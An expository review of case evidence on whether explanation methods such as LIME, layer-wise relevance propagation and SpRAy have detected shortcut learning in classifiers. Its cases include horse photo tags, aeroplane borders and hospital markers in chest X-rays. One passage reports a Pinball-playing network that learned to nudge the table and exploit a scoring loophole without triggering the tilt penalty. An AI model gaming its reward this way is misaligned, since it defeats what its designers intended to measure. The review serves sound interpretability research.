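# Have explanation methods caught AI models using shortcuts? The case evidence

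## What a shortcut is and what counts as catching one

In machine learning, a shortcut is a clue that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model that recognizes cows by the grass under them relies on a shortcut, and it will score well as long as the cows in its photographs stand on grass. Many papers call this a "spurious correlation" or "spurious signal". Explanation methods are procedures for showing what a trained model's decisions depend on, and one of the main arguments for them is that they expose shortcuts that test scores don't reveal. This argument relies on a few frequently cited cases, including an image classifier that recognized horses by a photographer's tag and models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays partly from marks unrelated to the disease. How strongly these cases support the argument depends on how researchers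 found the shortcuts.

Definitions of a shortcut differ slightly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define it by its effect in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a spurious signal by its relation to the task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, so it is a spurious signal if a model can predict the age from it. They add that a domain expert has to judge whether a signal is spurious.

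### Clever Hans

Researchers call it Clever Hans behavior when a model gets right answers by using a shortcut. The name comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked it questions, and the horse tapped out the answers with its hoof. It also answered some strangers correctly when von Osten was away. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

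*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that explained how the horse answered questions. When the questioner knew which number was on a card, the horse tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present knew, it was right in 8% of 49 trials. In tests with large blinders, 89% of its answers were right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. The horse was responding to people's posture. Without realizing it, questioners bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the number they expected.

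Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked the horse to add 3 and 4, held still until it had reached 14, and got 14 as the answer. 26 trials of this kind gave similar results. He had now shown both that the horse lost its skill without the cue and that he could use the cue to produce wrong answers. This is a demanding standard of proof, and a good one for judging the AI cases.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

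Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest and then measure its accuracy on the part they set aside. This test can catch a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that uses a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same clue in both the training data and the test data.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three pass the held-out test, where the same pattern holds, so the test score doesn't show which rule the network learned. It had learned position. When the researchers broke the link between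 shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance.

In *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) list this style of evaluation as one cause of the problem, since it masks a model's reliance on shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that it also distorts the choice between candidate models, because developers often compare them on data that contain the same clue. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), even foundation models, which are large general-purpose models with billions of parameters and very varied training data, remain prone to relying on shortcuts.

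The pattern that a shortcut relies on may not hold in an external test, which uses data from a source the model did not train on. But the test requires such data, and a drop in the score could mean that the model used a shortcut or that the new data are harder. An explanation of the model's decisions might help identify the cause.

### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the decision. Drawn over an image, the scores form a heatmap, which some papers call a saliency map or relevance map. Some attribution methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, treats the model as a sealed box and experiments on it. It divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies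 with a random selection of patches grayed out, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum that reproduces those outputs as closely as possible, by minimizing

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, and g(z′) is the weighted sum's estimate of that output, calculated only from which patches are still visible. The factor π(z) makes copies that resemble the original count more. Only a few patches may receive a weight, so that a person can understand the result. For text, words replace patches.

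This design cannot express some shortcuts. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", and no selection of patches can show the reason because the tint covers the whole image.

Concept activation measures how much a model's decisions depend on a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag". Somebody must think of the tag before the method can test for it. Training point ranking sorts the training examples by their influence on a single prediction. If the top examples all carry the same tag, a reader who notices this may suspect that the model is using the tag as a shortcut.

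### The wolf and the husky

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave one of the most familiar examples of a caught shortcut. They hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on these photographs, using logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose.

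They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the ten images with LIME's explanations. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using, and the majority judgment counted.

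The number of students who trusted the bad model fell from 10 of 27 before the explanations to 3 afterwards. The number who named snow rose from 12 to 25.

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the images twice without explanations. Part of the effect could therefore come from the second look, or from a hint students took from hearing the same questions again. Twelve students had already mentioned snow after seeing only ten predictions without explanations, although all of them had offered other guesses as well. The researchers also call the sample small.

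The experiment's main limit as evidence of detection is that Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the shortcut before they ran LIME. They write, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". They showed that explanations can help trained people recognize a shortcut that is large, visible and certain to be there, but they did not discover one.

Later accounts tend to drop this detail. Adebayo and colleagues, who are critical of explanation methods, cite the experiment as a case of LIME revealing an Inception model's reliance on snow, but leave out how the model came about. Delzer and Bender list it with the horse photographs as a popular example of a shortcut in image classification. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on AI folklore, quotes a 2017 article that describes the wolf classifier as a network that accidentally went wrong while learning to tell dogs from wolves. The essay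 is mainly about an older tale, in which a military network learned to recognize the weather or the time of day instead of tanks. Years of searching turned up many contradictory versions and no primary source, and the essay concludes that the episode probably never happened. Shortcut stories are easy to remember and rarely checked, which is a reason to go back to the original papers.

### The newsgroup texts

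The same 2016 paper also describes a shortcut that nobody had arranged. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts on atheism from posts on Christianity in "20 newsgroups", a standard collection of about 18,000 posts from online discussion groups. The classifier reached 94.0% accuracy on the usual held-out test. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class.

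For an external test, the researchers collected 819 web pages on atheism and 819 on Christianity. They trained a second version of the classifier on texts from which they had removed by hand many of the words that would not generalize to other sources.

| Classifier | Usual newsgroup test | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

With two classes of equal size, guessing gives 50%, so the original classifier had learned little that was useful elsewhere. Anyone choosing between the two by the usual test would have picked the worse one. But the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points on the web pages, so the words the researchers removed account for only part of the original's drop. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways, and the cleaning may have missed some clues.

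Workers recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better of two classifiers when they saw explanations of both side by side. In a further experiment, workers marked words in the explanations that they thought the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took just under eleven minutes of work in total and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

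The case is weaker as a discovery because the shortcut was on record before the 2016 paper. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for version 0.15 of the free machine-learning library scikit-learn, warned that classifiers pick up on message headers such as "NNTP-Posting-Host" and that the results would not generalize. The library's developers had seen this without a special explanation method, by listing the words to which a simple classifier gave the most weight. When they stripped headers, signatures and quoted passages from the test texts, the classifier's F-score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.88 to 0.78. *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, the note that accompanied scikit-learn's code for stripping the texts, named "nntp", "posting" and "host" as three of the most informative features for many classifiers. LIME highlighted two of those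 three words.

Not everyone sees a warning in a manual. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalize, and they cite an earlier study whose participants overlooked the problem even after examining many of a classifier's mistakes. LIME was of some use in making the fault plain to people who might well have missed it, but the fault was already known.

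### Four questions for every case

The two examples suggest what to ask whenever somebody credits an explanation method with a catch.

Some shortcuts arise naturally in the training data, and others are planted there by researchers on purpose. When researchers plant a shortcut, they know the right diagnosis and can score a method or a person against it, which is rarely possible with real data. But a planted shortcut may be much more obvious than a natural one, as when every wolf in the training photos has snow behind it and no husky does.

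Catching a shortcut is much harder when nobody suspected it beforehand. Someone who already suspects that a model relies on snow can check a few heatmaps to see whether the snow is highlighted. Without that suspicion, they would have to notice the pattern among many explanations and recognize that it is odd. Success at confirming a suspected shortcut is therefore poor evidence about whether people can find an unsuspected one.

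People may first suspect a shortcut because of an explanation, but also because of a suspiciously high score, a failure on outside data or a look at the raw files. In the case of the horse, suspicion came from the trials in which nobody knew the answer, and the search for the cue came after. If an explanation is used only at that later stage, it helps locate a fault that people already knew existed. That is useful, but it does not show that the method would have found the fault alone.

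*Did an intervention test or an external test confirm it?* Explanations can mislead, so a highlighted tag is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. An intervention test adds or removes the suspected clue and checks whether the model's answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues take inputs that lack the clue and that the model does not assign to the class in question, add the clue, and record the share that switch to that class. They count a model as reliant on the clue if the share is above 0.85, and as normal if it stays below 0.1 for every clue and every class. An external test measures how much accuracy the model loses on data from a different source than its training data, but it cannot by itself attribute the loss to a particular clue. The newsgroup case has both kinds of support, though for different classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues ran an external test on web pages, and the scikit-learn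 developers ran an intervention test by stripping the headers.

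## A photographer's tag that stood for a horse

The horse photographs are a better test of explanation methods than the wolves and huskies, because nobody arranged the shortcut. They belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs used for years to compare programs that recognize 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two of these programs, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that describes small patches of a picture, summarizes the descriptions statistically and adds up the results with learned weights.

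The network scored only slightly higher than the Fisher vector model on horses. Its average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.60%, against 80.45% for the Fisher vector model. But the heatmaps showed that the network's decisions depended mostly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's depended mostly on the lower left corner, where some pictures had a source tag, a small copyright notice. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and those pictures came from a single online collection.

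The researchers tested the tag much as Pfungst had tested his signals to the horse, by taking it away and by supplying it falsely. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They show these edits only on example pictures, but across the test set, the Fisher vector model also found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with a tag than in pictures without one, while the tag made little difference to the network.

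The same team had first reported the tag in *Analyzing Classifiers*, by Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), which appeared as a preprint in December 2015 and at a conference in 2016. They wanted to measure how much each model relied on an object's surroundings and to find out whether two models with similar scores had learned equally good features. The models had not done so for boats, because the Fisher vector model relied on the water. The team wasn't looking for tags, but found this one through a heatmap for horses.

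The scores might also have raised suspicion. The Fisher vector model's average precision was 80% for horses, but between 42% and 60% for the other five animals in the collection. That gap would not have revealed what the model was using, though. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that the tag went unnoticed for almost a decade and probably still would have without methods like theirs. They concede that a very attentive person could have spotted it in the photographs. Even then, finding out which of the two models relied on it would have taken a further test.

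### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The researchers made these heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which combines signals from the layer before. LRP starts from the model's output, such as its score for "horse", and shares that number out backward, layer by layer, until every pixel has a part of it. The share that a neuron receives is called its relevance. The basic rule is

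R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, in the simplest case the strength of i's signal times the weight of the connection. The sum over k is the total that neuron j received. If a neuron has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the first input supplied three quarters of the total, so it receives 1.5, and the second receives 0.5. An input that feeds several neurons receives a share from each. Because the rule divides relevance without creating or losing any, the scores of all the pixels add up to the model's output.

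The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the two inputs had contributed 3 and −2.9, the total would be 0.1, and the rule would assign 60 to one and −58 to the other. Researchers therefore use variants, one of which adds a constant to the total. This keeps the scores from becoming so large, but the pixel scores no longer add up exactly. Bach and colleagues chose this variant for the Fisher vector model because it gave the best heatmaps. To judge the heatmaps, they replaced parts of a picture's description with random content, starting with the most relevant parts. The model's score fell faster than when they replaced parts in random order. This shows that the heatmaps contain information about the model, although random order is an easy standard to beat.

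Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to a network that had learned to play Pinball on an Atari console. Late in training, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the flippers. The recorded games showed that this was because the network was nudging the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a scoring switch without ever triggering the tilt penalty. The network was exploiting a loophole in the game rather than a shortcut in data, since the points were valid under the programmers' rules.

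### From single heatmaps to a whole collection

Someone who looks at heatmaps one at a time can easily miss a shortcut that affects only some pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a four-step method that sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups.

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. The researchers used grids of 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
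3. Link each heatmap to the few that are most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few links to the rest.
4. Use the "eigengap" to judge how many distinct groups there are.

The last step uses a matrix L = D − W, where W records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each one has. The eigenvalues of L are numbers that describe its structure. Listed from smallest to largest, they begin with one zero for every group that has no links to the others, so three separate groups give three zeros and then a jump. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes the first values only close to zero, but there is still a jump, called the eigengap, if the groups are distinct. The researchers used a rescaled version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

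For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures, the jumps came after the third and fourth values. The researchers looked at the groups and identified four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in upright pictures
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings of riding
- detecting a source tag in wide pictures

When the researchers applied the same procedure to the photographs themselves, or to the network's heatmaps, the horse pictures formed one connected group, so the separate groups in the Fisher vector model's heatmaps reflected how that model made its decisions rather than how the photographs looked. The researchers also ranked all 20 classes by how clearly the Fisher vector model's heatmaps fell into groups. Horses came first, so someone who had never heard of the tag would have had good reason to start with that class.

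But the researchers had known about the tag for about three years by then, so the horse result was a successful test of the method on a known case. The paper also says SpRAy summarizes a model's strategies "without any human interaction", but only the sorting is automatic. A person still has to look at each group and work out what its pictures have in common.

### The borders of the aeroplane pictures

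SpRAy also revealed a previously unknown shortcut in the neural network, the model that had seemed sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the team had scaled the training photographs to 256 pixels on the longer side and filled the empty strips by repeating the edge pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue strips above and below the picture, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane.

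The earlier work gave no sign of this. Bach and colleagues had concluded from their heatmaps that the network based its decisions on the object and ignored its surroundings. They had divided the average relevance of pixels outside the object's frame by the average inside it, and aeroplanes were among the classes with the lowest ratios. But an average over a whole class can hide what happens in a small group of pictures. The team had also inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the borders.

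Aeroplanes stood out in the SpRAy results because the smallest eigenvalues of the network's heatmaps had several large jumps between them, a sign of very distinct strategies. When the researchers plotted the heatmaps with similar ones close together, they saw a small separate group in which relevance was concentrated along the top and bottom edges.

To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared six ways of making the pictures square. Besides repeating the edge pixels, they tried mirroring the picture at its edge, cropping it, and filling the strips with sky blue, a random single color or random noise. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the network's average score for "aeroplane", noise the most and sky blue the least. On pictures of other things, plain strips of a suitable color raised the "aeroplane" score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. The effect was larger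 for wide pictures, which have the strips above and below, than for upright ones, which have them at the sides.

This is the strongest detection in the paper by the four questions from the first section. The shortcut arose naturally, nobody had suspected it, an explanation method gave the first sign of it, and intervention tests confirmed it. The case also shows that having heatmaps is not enough, because the same experts had earlier drawn the wrong conclusion from this evidence.

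The shortcut was weaker than the horse tag. The network did not rely mainly on the borders, and with noise in the strips its heatmaps still highlighted much the same parts of the actual photograph. The test results are average changes in the score, not counts of changed answers. The researchers predict many false alarms if somebody used the network with a camera pointed at the sky. They were unusually well placed to interpret what they saw because they had added the strips themselves. An outsider who received only the finished network might have noticed the highlighted edges without knowing what they meant.

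### Searching larger collections and removing shortcuts

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, few enough for a person to compare the eigenvalues of each. In *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) adapted SpRAy to collections with hundreds of classes and millions of pictures, such as ImageNet. Their version scores each class, and the score is high when the groups of heatmaps lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group. An expert then has to inspect the highest-scoring classes to judge whether the model is using a shortcut.

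They also proposed two ways to remove a shortcut after finding it. The first is to add the unwanted feature to training pictures of all classes and continue training. If a tag appears on cars and boats as often as on horses, it no longer helps to identify horses.

The second method changes the model without retraining it. The researchers collect pictures with and without the feature and find the direction v in the network's internal representation that separates them. They then insert a step that replaces each representation x with

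h(x) = x − v(vᵀx) + v(vᵀz)

where v has length 1 and z is the average representation of the pictures without the feature. If a picture with a tag has a value of 5 along this direction and the average clean picture has a value of 1, the step changes the 5 to 1 and leaves everything else alone. This works well only if the network stores nothing useful along the same direction.

Anders and colleagues report that these corrections significantly reduced Clever Hans behavior. They describe similar artifacts in ImageNet, in a collection of faces and in a collection of skin lesion images. They explain that natural shortcuts are hard to find because they almost always appear alongside real evidence, so they influence the model less than a trigger that an attacker hides in the training data, which has to override the real evidence.

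### An independent trial of SpRAy

Delzer and Bender tested both the corrections and SpRAy in April 2026, under deliberately hard conditions. They used five collections of pictures. For each of four collections, they built two versions in which a clue was strongly tied to the right answer, with 1,000 pictures for training and tuning. The smallest groups contained only ten pictures. One such group was smiling faces with a faint watermark, where most smiling faces had a bold one. The fifth collection, of ovarian follicles, had a natural clue, the size of the follicle. This made nine settings.

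When the researchers gave the methods that needed them correct labels for the clue, an explanation-based correction gave the best result in eight of the nine cases. They measured accuracy for each combination of class and clue and took the average. In one version of the simplest collection, which shows colored squares on a plain background, the uncorrected model reached 51.1%. The best explanation-based correction raised this to 94.5%, and the better of the two alternatives to 61.3%.

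The most successful method was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It alters pictures just enough to change the model's answer, asks a teacher whether the right answer has changed too, and retrains the model on the cases where it has not. Bender is one of its developers. The teacher in these trials was a second model trained on balanced data, which a real user might not have. One of the alternatives was also at a disadvantage, because it had to reuse training pictures although its inventors recommend fresh ones. These trials tested repairs to a known fault, so the SpRAy results are more relevant to finding one.

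Most of the corrections require labels showing which pictures contain the clue. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce these labels and compared them with the true ones. The table gives the share of labels that were correct in the worst and best groups SpRAy identified.

| Collection | Clue | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | background brightness | 81.8–100% | 98.4–100% |
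| Smiling faces | boldness of a watermark | 20.0–99.4% | no usable labels |
| Blond hair | gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |
| Tissue samples | color cast from the hospital | 72.7–99.6%, one class only | 64.5–99.8% |
| Follicles | follicle size | 63.4–96.5% | (one version only) |

The high figures mostly belong to the large groups, where a label is likely to be right anyway. The 20% is for the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 pictures to that group, and only six belonged there. Poor labels also affected the repairs. One correction raised accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels.

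Delzer and Bender had expected better results for the watermark because of the horse tag. But the tag was either present or absent, and a fifth of the horse pictures had it. The watermark was on every face and varied continuously from faint to bold, and the groups that broke the pattern were tiny. Labeling every picture correctly is also harder than noticing that one group of heatmaps looks odd, which was all the aeroplane case required.

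Some of the failures may have revealed real shortcuts. In the tissue samples, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of the image and happened to appear in only one class. In the blond hair collection, it often grouped them by background color, which the researchers suspect was also linked to the right answer by chance. They had no correct labels for these features and did not pursue them.

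A more serious weakness of SpRAy as a detector is that it needed so much human help. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps and drew the boundaries between groups by hand. They tried many settings, and clear heatmaps did not reliably lead to clear groups. They knew throughout which clue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have obtained the same results.

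## Shortcuts found in medical models

Shortcuts in medical models matter more than shortcuts in models that recognise horses and aeroplanes, because they can lead to misdiagnosis. Researchers can also check medical models for shortcuts by testing them on X-rays from another hospital. In the two best-known cases, they did this before looking at any heatmaps.

### Recognizing the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above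 a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model trained to detect pneumonia on a mix of NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same mix, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each of its own sources alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. A model can do better on the mix than on either source if it recognizes where an image came from and pneumonia is more common in one source. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The researchers calculated that simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

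The researchers then trained another network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps for a sample of NIH images showed especially strong evidence in the corners, including at a metal token that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 squares each, about 36 squares per image were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

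These heatmaps explain the network that identified the hospital, so they show that the clue was readable in the images, but not that the pneumonia model used it. The evidence that it did comes from an experiment that used no explanation method. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two systems differed. They trained a model on each set and measured its AUC.

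| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | New images from both | Images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the disease more closely, the model scored higher on images from familiar sources and lower on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

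Shortcuts can also exist within one hospital. A network correctly identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers learned what distinguished the departments' images only by looking through them. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colors, with air white instead of black.

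Zech and colleagues also describe a kind of shortcut that an external test can miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the model might do well on data from other hospitals and still miss untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis. A heatmap highlighting the tube would be more useful here than a test on another hospital's X-rays.

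### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many papers reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether these models had learned anything about the disease. They were suspicious from the start because developers had few images of the new disease and often took COVID-19 cases from one dataset and cases without it from another. Any difference between the two datasets then predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

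According to the University of Washington's Allen School, where the researchers worked, they next trained networks using the same approach as the published papers and tested them on held-out images from the same data and on images from a second dataset. Performance stayed high on the held-out images, but accuracy fell by half on the second dataset. They then trained models on the second dataset, which seemed safer because all its images came from a single region. These models did similarly badly on outside data.

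The researchers turned to explanation methods only after that. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, which includes interviews with DeGrave and Janizek, reports that some heatmaps highlighted the lungs and others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The Allen School's account adds the left and right markers, the area around the diaphragm, and the patient's position.

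The researchers also used generative networks to alter X-rays so that a negative image looked positive, or the reverse. The altered images usually fooled the original models, so the models must have been using something that the generative networks had changed. But such a network can change many things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. In a simpler and more specific test, the researchers paired positive X-rays with negative ones and swapped the writing on them. This confirmed that the models' performance depended on text markers.

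### What the explanations added to the external test

The external test had already shown that the models would fail in other hospitals, which was enough for a developer who only had to decide whether to release them. The heatmaps and generated images suggested specific reasons for the failure, which the researchers could test by editing images.

Two recent papers on finding shortcuts in image models see the lack of detail about the shortcuts as the main gap in purely numerical tests. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that existing tests measure a model's reliance on shortcuts without showing where in the image the evidence lies. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (2026) says such tests give developers too little information to reduce the problem. Both research teams propose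 their own methods to fill the gap, so they have a stake in the argument, but DeGrave and colleagues' work supports it.

Janizek told the Allen School that a model might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the explanations made the problems clear only over many images. Another study suggests that the explanations also missed some causes. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) cropped every image to the area around the lungs, which removed most of the letters, dates and arrows near the edges. Their model still had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the sources it had trained on and 0.38 on others, which is worse than guessing.

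Ben Ahmed and colleagues considered the perfect score a warning because they doubted that any program could perfectly separate COVID-19 from other pneumonias by the lungs alone. They then trained the model further on 160 images from two of the sources it had failed on. Its accuracy on those sources improved, but those sources were no longer external, so the improvement could have come from new shortcuts. The researchers made heatmaps to check, but the results were inconclusive.

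Cropping may not be enough, partly because some clues cover the whole image. Scanners and image-processing software differ in the contrast and sharpness they produce. A heatmap cannot easily show such a clue, just as LIME cannot show a sepia tint. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, therefore built networks that react only to contrast or sharpness. They took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings, split them at random into two halves, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed disease, the network could learn only the change they had made.

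The researchers first tested these detectors on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and months. The detectors could barely separate the two groups, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56, but separated them perfectly after the researchers added a difference in contrast or sharpness. On COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, the AUCs were 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, compared with values close to 0.5 on three collections assembled by medical professionals.

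Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary COVID-19 models on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford data. The table shows these models' AUCs beside those of Ben Ahmed and colleagues' models.

| Study | Training data | Same sources | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | COVID-19 from Germany, pneumonia from the US | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | both from the Valencia region of Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |
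| Zhang and colleagues | COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

Only the model with the lowest score on its own sources kept its performance on other sources. The detectors found a likely cause of the COVIDx model's failure that a heatmap would probably have missed. But like the network that identified the hospital, they show only that a clue could be read from the data, not that the model used it. A researcher also has to suspect a clue, such as contrast, before building a detector for it.

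### Text in the images behind a foundation model

Developers can also look for a shortcut by calculating a model's accuracy separately for each source of its test data. This subgroup test needs no new images, but it needs a record of where each image came from. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined the same classifier with a subgroup test and with an explanation method that works without such records. The work appeared first as a preprint and later in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as their institute, BIFOLD, announced in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*.

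The classifier used PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images that turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, called a representation. Developers can then train a small classifier on these numbers to detect a particular disease. Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 older NIH X-rays, all without COVID-19, with 535 X-rays from a public GitHub collection, 342 of which showed COVID-19. This imitated how developers assembled data early in the pandemic.

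The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative images, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly. On the GitHub test images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the only 25 negative images (40%).

To find the cause, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It measures similarity by multiplying each number in one image's representation by the matching number in the other's and adding up the products. BiLRP divides this total among pairs of regions:

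BiLRP(x, x′) = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

Here Φ_k(x) is the kth number in the representation of image x, and ⊗ means that every region's share in one image is multiplied by every region's share in the other. Suppose the kth number is 2 for the first X-ray (1.5 from a written label and 0.5 from the lungs) and 3 for the second (2 from a label and 1 from the lungs). The product is 6, of which the two labels together contribute 1.5 × 2 = 3 and the two pairs of lungs only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

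For pairs of COVID-19 images, the similarity came mostly from written annotations in both images. Ordinary LRP heatmaps of the classifier helped explain the false alarms. The NIH images typically had an annotation in the upper right corner, which the classifier treated as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub images had different annotations, so the classifier often misclassified them as positive.

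BiLRP worked without source labels or a diagnosis to predict, which is an advantage when nobody has recorded the sources. The case is weaker evidence that BiLRP can reveal a shortcut before anyone suspects it, because the researchers modeled the dataset on a pattern that DeGrave and colleagues had already shown to be faulty, and they present the subgroup test before the explanation. As with the COVID-19 models, the explanation's clearest contribution was to identify the text as a likely cause.

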